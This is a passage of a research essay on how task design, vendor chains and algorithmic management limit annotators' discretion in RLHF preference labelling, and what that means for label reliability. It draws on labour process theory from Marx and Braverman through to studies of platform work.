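# How Platform Task Design Constrains Annotators' Judgement, and What This Means for the Reliability of Human Preference Labels

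## What is a human preference label, and what would make it reliable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Early in training, a language model learns only to predict how text continues, and it picks up harmful and useless patterns in that text. Developers then pay people, called annotators, to read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The record of each choice is a preference label. AI models now supply many such judgements, but developers still buy human ones, often through data companies such as Scale AI that recruit and manage the annotators.

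A company that sells labels has to deliver them on schedule and in a form its client can use. So it gives annotators written guidelines on what counts as a better answer, fixes the options on the screen and checks the results. Each of these steps can take away some discretion, meaning a worker's freedom to decide what to do, how to do it and when it is done well. Labour process theory, the branch of sociology that studies how employers who have bought workers' capacity to work turn it into actual work, would predict this loss. How the loss affects the labels depends on what they are supposed to measure.

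### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale. One model writes three correct sentences, while another fills a page with headings and examples but gets one fact wrong. Few developers publish how they collect labels recording which answer people prefer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes this collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. The chip company NVIDIA is a partial exception: Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how it gathered just over 40,000 labelled pairs from more than 6,400 annotators.

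Annotators on that project read the conversation and both answers. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use an AI model. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, difficulty of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to +3 ("Response 2 is much better") and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The scale had no zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier round of the same work, left out ties to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences. Annotators could choose a separate option when both answers were too bad to compare.

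In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people score each pair independently, and the researchers combine their scores into one. Suppose four annotators give the bread pair −2, −2, −1 and +2. Three prefer the short correct answer, and the fourth thinks the extra detail is worth one slip. The researchers keep the three scores that are closest together, which excludes the +2. Those three average −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the pair enters the dataset as "Response 1 is better". If the three closest scores had been more than two points apart, the researchers would have discarded the pair. They also exclude from training any pair whose average rounds to zero, which removed 22% of the remaining pairs.

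The fourth annotator may have had a good reason. *Hidden Consensus* points out that when several readings of a pair are valid, the method of aggregation determines which of them the learning system receives. Lambert notes that some pipelines also lose information by collecting graded verdicts, on scales of up to eight points, and then reducing them to "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that an answer was better than the alternative on the screen, so both answers may be wrong.

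Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the chosen answer in each pair tends to get a higher number than the rejected one. The reward model is useful because it can then score answers no annotator has read. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

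The choice of labels can considerably affect the trained model. Wang and colleagues trained one language model with different reward models. Before this training, it scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts. It scored 87.0 after training with a reward model built from the English-language labels in HelpSteer3-Preference, and 69.8 with one built from the multilingual labels. The two sets also differed in their prompts and in the company that managed the annotators, so the gap can't be attributed to label quality alone.

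Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the chosen and rejected answers themselves, so any flaws in the labels affect the language model directly.

### How often annotators agree

Developers cannot look up the true answer to "which of these is better?", so they usually check whether annotators agree with one another. The simplest figure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who toss coins will also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out alongside its many rivals, corrects for this:

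kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of their either/or choices, and each chooses the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, they would both choose left on 25% of pairs and both choose right on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

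The same 70% agreement means much less if both annotators choose the right-hand answer 80% of the time. Chance agreement then rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa drops to about 0.06. For graded verdicts, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Raw percentages, plain kappas and weighted kappas are therefore not comparable, which matters when a dataset's makers report only one number.

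Published agreement figures vary widely, even within one family of datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement on 1-to-5 ratings of single answers. The two later NVIDIA datasets and *TaP* (2025) record choices between answers. *TaP* reports agreement as a raw percentage for 300 randomly selected samples.

| Dataset | Date | Statistic | As first collected | After filtering |
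|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | June 2024 | weighted kappa | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence ratings | June 2024 | weighted kappa | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | weighted kappa | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | May 2025 | weighted kappa | – | 0.890 |
| TaP | June 2025 | raw agreement | nearly 80% | – |

The rise from the fourth column to the fifth should be interpreted with care. For HelpSteer2, the researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, kept only the three closest of up to five ratings, and had the data company remove the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. By the end they had excluded about half of all annotations. Some of the improvement probably came from annotators understanding the task better, but because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much.

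HelpSteer2-Preference is a cleaner case, because kappa rose only through filtering and no annotator changed a judgement. It rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when the researchers discarded outlying judgements and contested pairs, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose preferences averaged zero. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability. It describes agreement on the labels that remained, but a new group of annotators judging the original pairs would presumably agree at a level nearer 0.489.

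The filtering still made a practical difference. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on HelpSteer2 and on its predecessor, which had used one annotator per answer. The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better answer on 88.8% of a standard benchmark, compared with 66.1% for the one trained on the predecessor. HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and stronger answers, so the extra annotators and the filtering account for only part of the improvement.

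Designers can also raise agreement before anyone starts work by offering fewer options. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 101 papers on subjective annotation with the methods of qualitative social research. They found that annotation teams often chose binary labels because they wanted higher agreement, though this lost some nuance. Teams also typically fixed the labels in advance, so an annotator who found that none of them fitted could at most mark the item "unsure" or "neutral".

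### Consistent labels can still be wrong

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that labelling is a form of measurement and should be judged like any other. Someone defines a concept, such as helpfulness, and turns the definition into an instrument, here a screen with guidelines and a scale. Annotators then apply the instrument to answers. Ideally, someone finally checks whether the results are reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid, meaning that they capture the intended concept.

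If the guidelines' only rule were to choose the longer answer, every annotator would choose the page about stale bread over the three correct sentences. They would also agree on all the other pairs, and would give the same labels again next month. If the longer answer appeared on the left half the time, kappa would be 1, which means perfect agreement. The labels would accurately record which answer was longer without measuring its quality.

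Real guidelines are never that crude, but they can cause the same problem. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect a truly ambiguous question. In *TaP*, for example, AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of choices, while humans agreed on nearly 80%. The models could be better judges, but they could equally share habits, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

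When annotators disagree, the remedy depends on why. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes, all of which could arise with the bread pair. An annotator may have skipped the last paragraph of the long answer (error). The guidelines may not specify whether one wrong fact outweighs a page of useful detail (ambiguity). The prompt may not indicate how much the user wanted to read (impossibility). Annotators may value thoroughness differently (subjectivity). Or one of them may have pasted in a chatbot's verdict, which isn't a human preference, however sensible it is (identity). Retraining careless annotators fixes error but doesn't clarify an ambiguous guideline. Yet according to research that Harvey and colleagues cite, annotation managers often treat all low agreement as error and reject the work without paying for it.

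Most of the ten researchers interviewed knew that high agreement among annotators does not guarantee correct labels. Those who managed annotation projects pursued high agreement anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

Reliability also depends on whether the same person gives the same judgement twice, not only on whether different people agree. Researchers rarely test this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a test, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, they found 683 cases of one annotator scoring two nearly identical items. In 136 of these (a fifth), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the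 same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Both datasets record scores, and a direct choice between two answers may well be more stable than a score. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. They think a label measures a preference when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, already hold a settled view, and use an interface that doesn't distort that view. Problems arise on contested matters such as political neutrality or emotional support. Repeating the question won't catch every failure there, because annotators can be consistent while measuring different things. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes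 it to mean "emotionally supportive".

Random labelling errors average out over many labels, but systematic errors lean in one direction, so collecting more labels only makes the wrong result more precise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so their ratings were not just scattered randomly around the same average. Part of that gap may arise because someone who rates nearly every prompt at the top of the scale has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent annotators gives a better reward model.

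### What annotators are there to do

The validity of a preference label can only be judged against what the label is meant to measure, and developers are often vague about that. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might play.

When annotators act as an extension of a system's designers, they label the many cases the designers have no time for, answering as they think the designers would. The designers lose nothing by overruling a label they dislike. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

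Annotators who serve as evidence give designers a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category. Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement, though it did keep a chat channel open for discussing hard cases.

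Annotators in the role of authority settle a question because of who they are. On this view, a random or representative group of the public can act as a "mini-legislature" whose decision counts even for designers who think it is wrong. Annotators have this authority only if their group represents the public and the company accepts its decisions. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, where reasonable people continue to disagree, and the role of extension for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited.

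The usual quality checks don't suit every role. Companies often test annotators on reference items, which are tasks whose answers the client has already fixed. This measures how closely an annotator's judgements match the designers', which is what extension requires. Checking whether annotators agree with each other makes sense for extension and for evidence about facts, because both call for a single answer. It makes little sense for evidence about community views or for authority. If 60% of a community finds a joke offensive, a unanimous panel of annotators misrepresents that community.

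Extension and authority also differ on annotators' discretion. Under extension, removing it is mostly a gain, because detailed guidelines, worked examples and corrections help annotators apply the designers' view to more cases. Under authority, those measures destroy the independence that gave the annotators' decision its standing. For this reason, Coyne calls mixing the two flatly inconsistent, and warns that a company could present its model's values as the public's choice while keeping control of the result.

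When a label is treated as evidence of which answer is better, task design can increase agreement between annotators while making their combined judgement less accurate. Suppose three annotators each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 58% of pairs, and a majority vote of the three is right on 78.4%. If they all strictly follow the same rule instead, and that rule is right 70% of the time, agreement rises to 100% but the majority vote's accuracy falls to 70%, because three copies of one judgement carry no more information than one.

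A better rule, with 90% accuracy, would easily beat the vote of three annotators using their own judgement, so the arithmetic doesn't show that guidelines do harm, only that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. The case against a binding rule is stronger when the labels are meant to be evidence about community views, because designers who dictate the answer will learn only what they already thought.

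Giving annotators discretion does not by itself turn their labels into evidence or authority either. OpenAI instructed its annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that an annotator reading this could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own sense of the words. If annotators settle this differently, their labels mix answers to different questions, which may partly explain why agreement in RLHF is so often low.

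So tight control may make the labels reliable for a developer who wants annotators to extend company policy. For a developer who wants to learn what people find helpful, or who wants the public to decide, it is harder to tell whether platforms' control removes random error from annotators' judgement or replaces that judgement with a systematic error they all share, which measuring agreement would not detect.

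## What does labour process theory say about control and judgement at work?

Labour process theory starts from the fact that hiring someone doesn't settle how much work they will do, or how well. Employers can address this problem by taking control of the worker's decisions. Karl Marx described the problem in the 1860s, and Harry Braverman built a theory of modern management on it in 1974. Sociologists have since extended that theory to work that employers organise through software.

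### What an employer buys

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguished labour power, a person's capacity to work, from labour, the work itself. Labour power includes every mental and physical ability the work calls on. Marx compared the distinction to digestion, which requires more than a good stomach. An employer agrees to pay for labour power, usually for a fixed period, and gets the labour only afterwards.

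People sell their labour power when they have nothing else to sell. A shoemaker who owns leather and tools can sell boots, but one who owns neither has to work for an employer, using the employer's materials and largely on the employer's terms.

Marx thought profit came from the difference between what a day's labour power costs and what a day's labour produces. In his example, the food, fuel and other goods a worker needs for a day take six hours of labour to produce, which is half a working day. The employer pays the worker enough to buy them and keeps what the worker produces in the other half. Most economists reject the theory of value behind this calculation, but employers have a reason to control work even if the theory is wrong. An employer who pays $20 for an hour does better if the worker finishes ten tasks in that hour than if she finishes six.

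In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) observed that an employer can calculate fairly precisely what a machine will add to the cost of each product. Nobody can do that for hired time, because the result depends on the workers' attitudes, their past experience and how managers organise the work. People can learn to do almost anything, so they are worth more to an employer than an ox, which can do only a few things, but they are also less predictable. They also have little stake in the employer's profit. Braverman concluded that employers have to take over decisions about how the work is done.

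Later theorists disputed that conclusion. An employer who can't predict what workers will do could dictate every step, but could also try to win their loyalty or set up the work so that they push themselves. Braverman thought dictating the steps was the basis of all modern management, and took most of his evidence from one engineer's writings.

### How Taylor took decisions away from workers

Frederick Winslow Taylor developed scientific management in American steel and machine works from the 1880s. As a new gang boss at the Midvale Steel Company, he tried to get the lathe operators to produce more. They refused, and the fight lasted three years. Taylor admitted that they had good reason to refuse, because employers cut the piece rate when workers produced more, so the workers ended up doing more for the same money. He taught unskilled labourers to run the lathes, but they sided with the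 existing operators. He then halved the labourers' piece rate and fined operators for every broken machine, whether or not it was their fault.

Taylor blamed the problem on managers' ignorance of the work. He estimated that the men under him together knew ten times as much about it as he did. They could therefore decide among themselves how long a job should take, and he could not prove them wrong.

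Taylor set out to acquire his machinists' knowledge. Cutting metal on a lathe involves a dozen variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool, and the depth and speed of the cut. Over twenty-six years, he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a special slide rule that gave the best combination for each job. The machinists then had to follow instructions based on these tests instead of relying on their own experience.

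Braverman saw a general method in this, in which managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They move all the planning into their own office, which Braverman calls the separation of conception from execution. They then use what they have collected to specify each task in advance, including how to do it and how long to take. The separation is possible because a person, unlike a spider spinning a web, can carry out another's plan. Braverman expected managers to treat mental work in the same way, first separating it from manual work and then dividing it between people who make the rules and people who apply them.

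The method worked on simple jobs too. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, Taylor studied a gang of about 75 men who carried 92-pound bars of iron up a plank into railway wagons, each loading about 12½ tons a day. Taylor chose a man he called Schmidt and had a supervisor with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day and kept this up for three years. His output was nearly four times the old average, while his pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. Only about one in eight of the original gang could work at that pace. Braverman adds that employers stopped paying such premiums once they could enforce the faster pace.

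Dividing work up also makes it cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage explained in 1832. Suppose a ten-hour job includes two hours that need a specialist earning $50 an hour and eight that a worker earning $15 an hour could do. If the specialist does everything, the job costs $500. If the employer splits it, the job costs $220, with $100 going to the specialist and $120 to the other worker. The employer saves more than half even if nobody works any faster. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when cheaper, less accomplished men ran almost all the machines. Braverman's critics and followers came to call this process deskilling.

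### Bounded freedom, rules and games

Andrew Friedman, a political economist who studied British industry, argued in 1977 that employers had at least two strategies for controlling workers, whereas Braverman had written as if they had little choice but to follow Taylor. Under direct control, managers prescribe the work, supervise it closely and leave workers as little responsibility as possible. Under responsible autonomy, managers give workers some freedom over how to do the job and try to win their commitment, hoping they will use that freedom in the firm's interest.

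Workers under direct control have little reason or room to adapt when something unexpected happens, while workers with autonomy may use it for their own purposes. Friedman thought managers tended to offer autonomy to workers they could not easily replace and to use direct control on the rest. If he was right, we would expect a labelling company to give more freedom to a cardiologist who judges medical answers than to one of thousands of interchangeable crowdworkers, even if both fill in the same form.

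Richard Edwards, an American economist, argued in *Contested Terrain* (1979) that any system of control has to do three things, which Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) summarise in *Algorithms at Work* as direction, evaluation and discipline. Direction means telling workers what to do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation means checking their work, correcting mistakes and finding out who is falling short. Discipline means rewarding and punishing them so that they cooperate.

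Edwards argued that American employers combined these in different ways over time. Under simple control, a boss gives orders in person and decides whom to reward or dismiss. Under technical control, machinery such as an assembly line sets the order and pace of the work. Under bureaucratic control, the employer uses written rules, job descriptions and promotion ladders, so instructions appear to come from company policy rather than from a particular manager.

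The Canadian historian Craig Heron doubted this chronology. In *The Anatomy of Work* (1982), he pointed out that textile mills had technical control well before 1900 and that North American railways had bureaucratic control in the 1850s, almost a century before Edwards's turning point. Edwards's main example of a bureaucratic firm was Kodak, which had no union. Heron thought this choice hid the long and sometimes violent struggles in which other workers had forced employers to replace the foreman's whims with rules. The categories are still useful for describing what an employer does, even if they don't mark successive periods, and most workplaces mix them.

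Michael Burawoy asked why workers put in as much effort as they do. In the 1970s he took a job as a machine operator in a South Chicago engineering plant, which happened to be the one another sociologist, Donald Roy, had studied thirty years earlier. Managers set a quota for each job and paid extra for output above it. The operators called earning this extra pay "making out" and treated it as a game. They worked hard at it and bent official procedures to win, but kept to an unofficial ceiling of 140% of the quota.

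Burawoy argued that the game secured the operators' consent. They had narrow but real choices, and by making them they accepted the rules, including the rule that the company made a profit. When something went wrong, they blamed the auxiliary workers who had held them up, and seldom management. Lower-level managers often tolerated the rule-bending and even helped with it. In an interview, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (Social Science Space, 2025), he associated this way of organising work with advanced capitalism, particularly where unions were strong. His account may therefore fit a unionised factory better than people who work alone at home and can lose their access overnight.

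Heron found the description of the game fascinating but the conclusion unproven. People can choose whether to play baseball, but most have to go to work. An operator who plays hard at making out may be relieving boredom in a job she needs, without consenting to anything. Burawoy also compared the output of 185 fellow workers and found that age, race, education and marital status made only minor differences, which he took to mean that the shop itself shaped how people worked. There were too few women to compare the sexes. Even if Heron is right about consent, Burawoy's account is important for understanding judgement because the operators used their considerable skill to beat the quota, which is not always the same as making a good part.

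### Did Braverman get skill wrong?

Some critics accused Braverman of being sentimental about craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he had answered this in his introduction, where he wrote that he had always been a "modernizer" and welcomed the use of science in production. He objected to employers using it to take knowledge away from workers and give them little in return. This addresses the charge about his motives but doesn't establish how many people had ever enjoyed a craftsman's independence. Heron stresses how divided the nineteenth-century workforce already was between skilled craftsmen and less skilled men and women, so a history that starts with the craftsman will exaggerate how much the typical worker lost.

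Other critics complained that Braverman ignored resistance. This was partly deliberate, as Paul Sweezy's foreword to the book explains that Braverman left workers' consciousness for others to study. But the omission affects the theory, because if workers can defeat a system of control, its designers' intentions are a poor guide to what happens on the shop floor. Taylor's account of Midvale, which Braverman quotes at length, describes men who resisted for years. Several of the case studies that Andrew Zimbalist collected in 1979, including David Noble's on machinists and Michael Yarrow's on miners, also found that workers shaped the outcome.

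The argument about deskilling is harder to settle. Before Braverman, most American experts held that industry needed increasing skill. The sociologist Robert Blauner claimed in 1964 that workers' alienation had peaked with the assembly line and was falling as factories automated. Braverman's later critics said that he had underrated "reskilling", the new abilities that new technology requires. *Defending Marx and Braverman* attributes his declining influence to the collapse of the Soviet Union and a general retreat from class analysis, and denies that his insights had dated. Those events may explain why fewer people read him, but they don't show whether work became less skilled.

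His supporters can reply that Babbage's principle predicts both trends. Splitting a job creates a few demanding posts for planners and engineers and many simpler ones, so average skill could rise even as most people who did the original job ended up worse off. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because figures for the whole economy could fit either side. Researchers have to trace what happened to particular jobs.

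A skilled job can also allow little discretion. It may require a medical degree and still leave the worker almost nothing to decide. For preference labels, this matters more than the old dispute about average skill levels. A company that recruits experts raises the skill of its workforce, but it still keeps conception for itself if it gives those experts a fixed rule to apply.

Another objection is that written rules cannot capture everything a job requires. Tony Manwaring and Stephen Wood argued in 1985 that even routine jobs depend on tacit skill, which workers gain through experience and cannot fully put into words. An operator may hear that a machine is about to jam before any gauge shows it. People who work together also learn to cover for one another in ways no manual describes. Unions exploit this when they "work to rule", slowing production by having everyone follow the written procedures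 exactly and do nothing more.

Braverman's defenders can accept all of this, because managers may depend on tacit skill while refusing to recognise or pay for it. But this dependence limits what managers can achieve by separating conception from execution. Designers can narrow annotators' judgement with a long rulebook. Guidelines for preference labelling can't anticipate every pair of answers, though, so an annotator still has to decide whether a particular mistake about bread is serious.

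### From the factory to the platform

Researchers began applying these ideas to digital work when companies started using software to assign tasks, monitor people and set their pay, a practice known as algorithmic management. Kellogg and colleagues reviewed the research, sorted it by Edwards's three functions and found two mechanisms for each. Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The table compares these mechanisms with Edwards's three systems.

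| System | Direction | Evaluation | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A boss gives orders in person | The boss watches the work | The boss rewards or dismisses people at will |
| Technical | Machinery sets the order and pace of tasks | Records of speed, accuracy and time away from the machine | Other workers stand ready to take over |
| Bureaucratic | Job descriptions, rules, checklists and scripts | Supervisors' judgements and performance measures | Promotion, pay and dismissal under written policies |
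| Algorithmic | Software restricts the options and recommends actions | Software records behaviour and processes ratings | Software helps to replace some workers and reward others |

Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms can also create a different kind of control. Software can collect far more information than a foreman, act on it at once, and respond to each worker separately. It is also often opaque, so a worker may see her rating fall without learning what she did wrong. She can't easily dispute the standard, and her best option may be to guess what it is.

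The same review describes a version of Babbage's principle that needs no factory. An employer can divide a project into tiny tasks, send them to a crowd and have an algorithm combine the results. Researchers built large image datasets this way, with each person labelling single pictures without having to understand the whole dataset. Kellogg and colleagues don't deny that such systems create value, and most of the management and economics research they cite reports benefits, including more accurate decisions. But they argue that this research overlooks the struggle over control.

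Alessandro Gandini and Moritz Altenried took the theory further into platform work. Gandini argued in 2019 that the platform is itself the place where production happens, because it brings the buyer, the worker and the task together under its own rules. He paid particular attention to ratings, arguing that customers who score a worker do part of a manager's job, and that the worker has to perform emotional labour as well as complete the task. In *The Digital Factory* (2022), Altenried compared work in logistics, video gaming, crowdwork and social media. He used the term "digital Taylorism" for software that breaks up and monitors work as Taylor did, but with workers who can be scattered across the world.

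In *Old Wine in New Bottles or Novel Challenges*, the labour historian Görkem Akgöz (2024) praises Altenried for visiting many of the workplaces he describes and for showing the people behind the algorithms. But Akgöz questions whether the term "digital factory" can cover both a warehouse and a content moderation office, since it is abstract enough to hide how different they are. Akgöz also warns against assuming that a technology has the same effect on workers' autonomy wherever employers introduce it. The same caution applies to annotation, because evidence about delivery drivers doesn't tell us how much annotators decide for themselves.

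Other scholars doubt that platforms manage people in Taylor's way. Stark and Vanden Broeck (2024) treat algorithmic management as distinct from scientific management and link it to cooptation, in which a company draws on the efforts of people it doesn't employ. Vallas and Schor (2020) argue that platforms control some functions, such as allocating tasks, setting prices and collecting data, but leave working methods and schedules largely to the worker. Their description fits preference labelling less well than it fits a freelance designer who finds clients online, because detailed labelling guidelines are an attempt to specify methods.

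Labour process theory is harder to apply to self-employed workers. In Marx's terms, a platform that pays only for finished tasks seems to buy the product of labour rather than labour power, much as a customer buys boots from a shoemaker. A slow worker then costs the platform little, so the original reason for control appears to vanish.

The resemblance is weak, though. The shoemaker owns the leather and can sell the boots to anyone, whereas an annotator usually works on the client's prompts and answers, in someone else's software, and can't take a finished label to another buyer. Paying by the task doesn't end disputes about effort either, and Braverman argued that piecework made them worse because employers used the output records to revise the rates. Task-based pay also leaves the buyer unsure of quality, which is a serious problem when a judgement looks the same on screen whether it took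 ten minutes or ten seconds. So the theory can be extended to these workers, but we should expect more quality checking and less concern about idle time. Where platforms pay annotators by the hour, the older argument applies with little change.

### Four claims about the quality of judgement

Labour process theory, from Marx to Braverman, is about who has the power to decide how people work and who profits from it. The claim that control lowers the quality of what people produce is a further inference that needs its own evidence. Taylor's methods often made output more uniform. Machinists who relied on experience might have cut the same metal at different speeds, but his slide rule would have given them all the same speed. The slide rule was also based on more tests than any machinist could have run in a lifetime, so it could easily have been better than the judgement it replaced.

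An inspector can measure a machined part against a drawing without asking what the machinist thought of it. A preference label can be checked this way only when the annotator is meant to apply the developer's policy. If the label is meant to show what people prefer, leaving out the annotator's opinion could make it worse.

The theory suggests four ways in which control might damage annotators' judgement. Each is open to an objection, and experiments can test them.

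1. Scripting replaces the worker's judgement with the designer's. This follows from the separation of conception and execution. If it is true, detailed guidelines should make annotators agree more with one another and also share more of the designer's mistakes. Against it, tacit skill may survive the script, or the designer's rule may simply be better.

2. Fragmentation removes context that the worker needs. Someone who sees one reply from a long conversation may not know what the user was trying to do. On the other hand, Adam Smith argued in 1776, using the example of pin-making, that people get better at a task when they do only that task. A narrow question may also be easier to answer well.

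3. An imposed pace cuts deliberation. An annotator with two minutes for a long answer may not check its facts, and may judge it by its length or layout. But slow work isn't always careful work. Taylor's machinists worked slowly to protect their rates, and some comparisons may be so easy that extra time adds nothing.

4. Evaluation tied to penalties rewards conformity. An annotator who could lose pay for an unusual answer has a reason to choose the one she thinks the checker expects, much as Burawoy's operators worked to the quota. The same penalties may stop other annotators from clicking at random, though, and where the checker's answer is correct, conforming to it makes the label more accurate.

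## How is preference labelling organised, and where does it remove discretion?

Scripts, fragmented tasks, imposed pace and penalties can damage annotators' judgement only where companies use them. AI companies disclose little about whether they do, so most of the evidence comes from annotators, unions and leaked guidelines. Much of it concerns data work other than preference labelling, such as content moderation, in which workers decide which posts a social media site should remove.

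### From the AI company to the annotator

AI companies often buy preference labels from data vendors. NVIDIA got the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference through two of them, Scale AI and Translated. According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI bases annotators' pay on the project, the expertise it needs and the local cost of living.

The chain can be longer, as with Google, which buys ratings of its chatbot Gemini from GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, Fraizer (2025) put the number of raters at about 1,400 in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. Raters from staffing firms earned around two-thirds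 as much as those GlobalLogic employed directly, after the firms took their cut.

Google told Fraizer's magazine, *The Nation*, that these people are "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions. But Google also sets rules for how they rate, which GlobalLogic passes on. It is normal for a customer to specify what it buys, but in Braverman's terms, conception and execution now take place in different companies, and an annotator who finds a rule confusing may have no way to ask the person who wrote it. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), a former annotator remembers a kind and helpful team leader who often knew as little about new instructions as her team did.

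Vendors also have to compete for this work. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) by the Dutch research centre SOMO. Drawing on the same research, Dias (2026) adds in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that a single technology company can account for 48% of a vendor's profits, while technology companies use several vendors and shop around. This can affect how fast annotators work. One contractor on a Google project told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a manager had warned raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the vendor had not yet secured the project.

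How much discretion annotators have depends partly on how they are hired. In open crowdwork, clients post tasks on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and workers pick the ones they want. The instructions can be very short. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of research summaries. It asked them to "express which alternative you overall prefer" and to do their best on hard items. Participants could therefore decide for themselves what made a summary better, although some items tested their English. The study was an academic imitation of preference labelling, and companies may give their own crowdworkers stricter instructions.

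In managed outsourcing, firms such as GlobalLogic employ annotators, supervise them and send them tasks. Expert marketplaces such as Mercor recruit people with specialist knowledge, but specialists don't always get specialist work. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, yet all but one of the tasks were the same as everyone else's.

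These arrangements overlap. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, classes Scale AI's platform Outlier as crowdwork because it hires independent contractors and pays them by the task. But Outlier's contractors also describe managers, projects and appeals. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ that draws on more than 35 expert interviews, describes a similar mixture. At one firm, people rather than software assigned tasks, and workers chose their projects. So algorithmic management in data work often means that software does part of a manager's job and supervisors do the rest.

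### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a vendor asks an annotator to choose between the two answers about stale bread. The table lists the steps that may come before and after her choice, grouped by Edwards's three functions. It combines practices from several vendors because none has published its whole procedure.

| Step | What the company decides | What the annotator may still decide | Function |
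|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Whether she is fit to judge | Whether to apply | Evaluation |
| Guidelines | What counts as better and how much to check | How the rules apply to this pair | Direction |
| Answer options | Which verdicts she can give | Which verdict fits best | Direction |
| Skipping | Which pairs she may refuse | Whether a permitted reason applies | Direction |
| Timer | How long she has, or how long it will pay for | How to use the time | Direction |
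| Reference items | Which answer is correct | Whether to dispute it, if she finds out | Evaluation |
| Reviewer | Whether her label is acceptable | Whether to appeal, where she can | Evaluation |
| Quality score | Which mistakes and delays count | How to balance speed and care | Evaluation |
| Pay | Which work and which minutes earn money | Whether to put in unpaid time | Discipline |
| Removal | Whether she can continue | Whether to leave first | Discipline |

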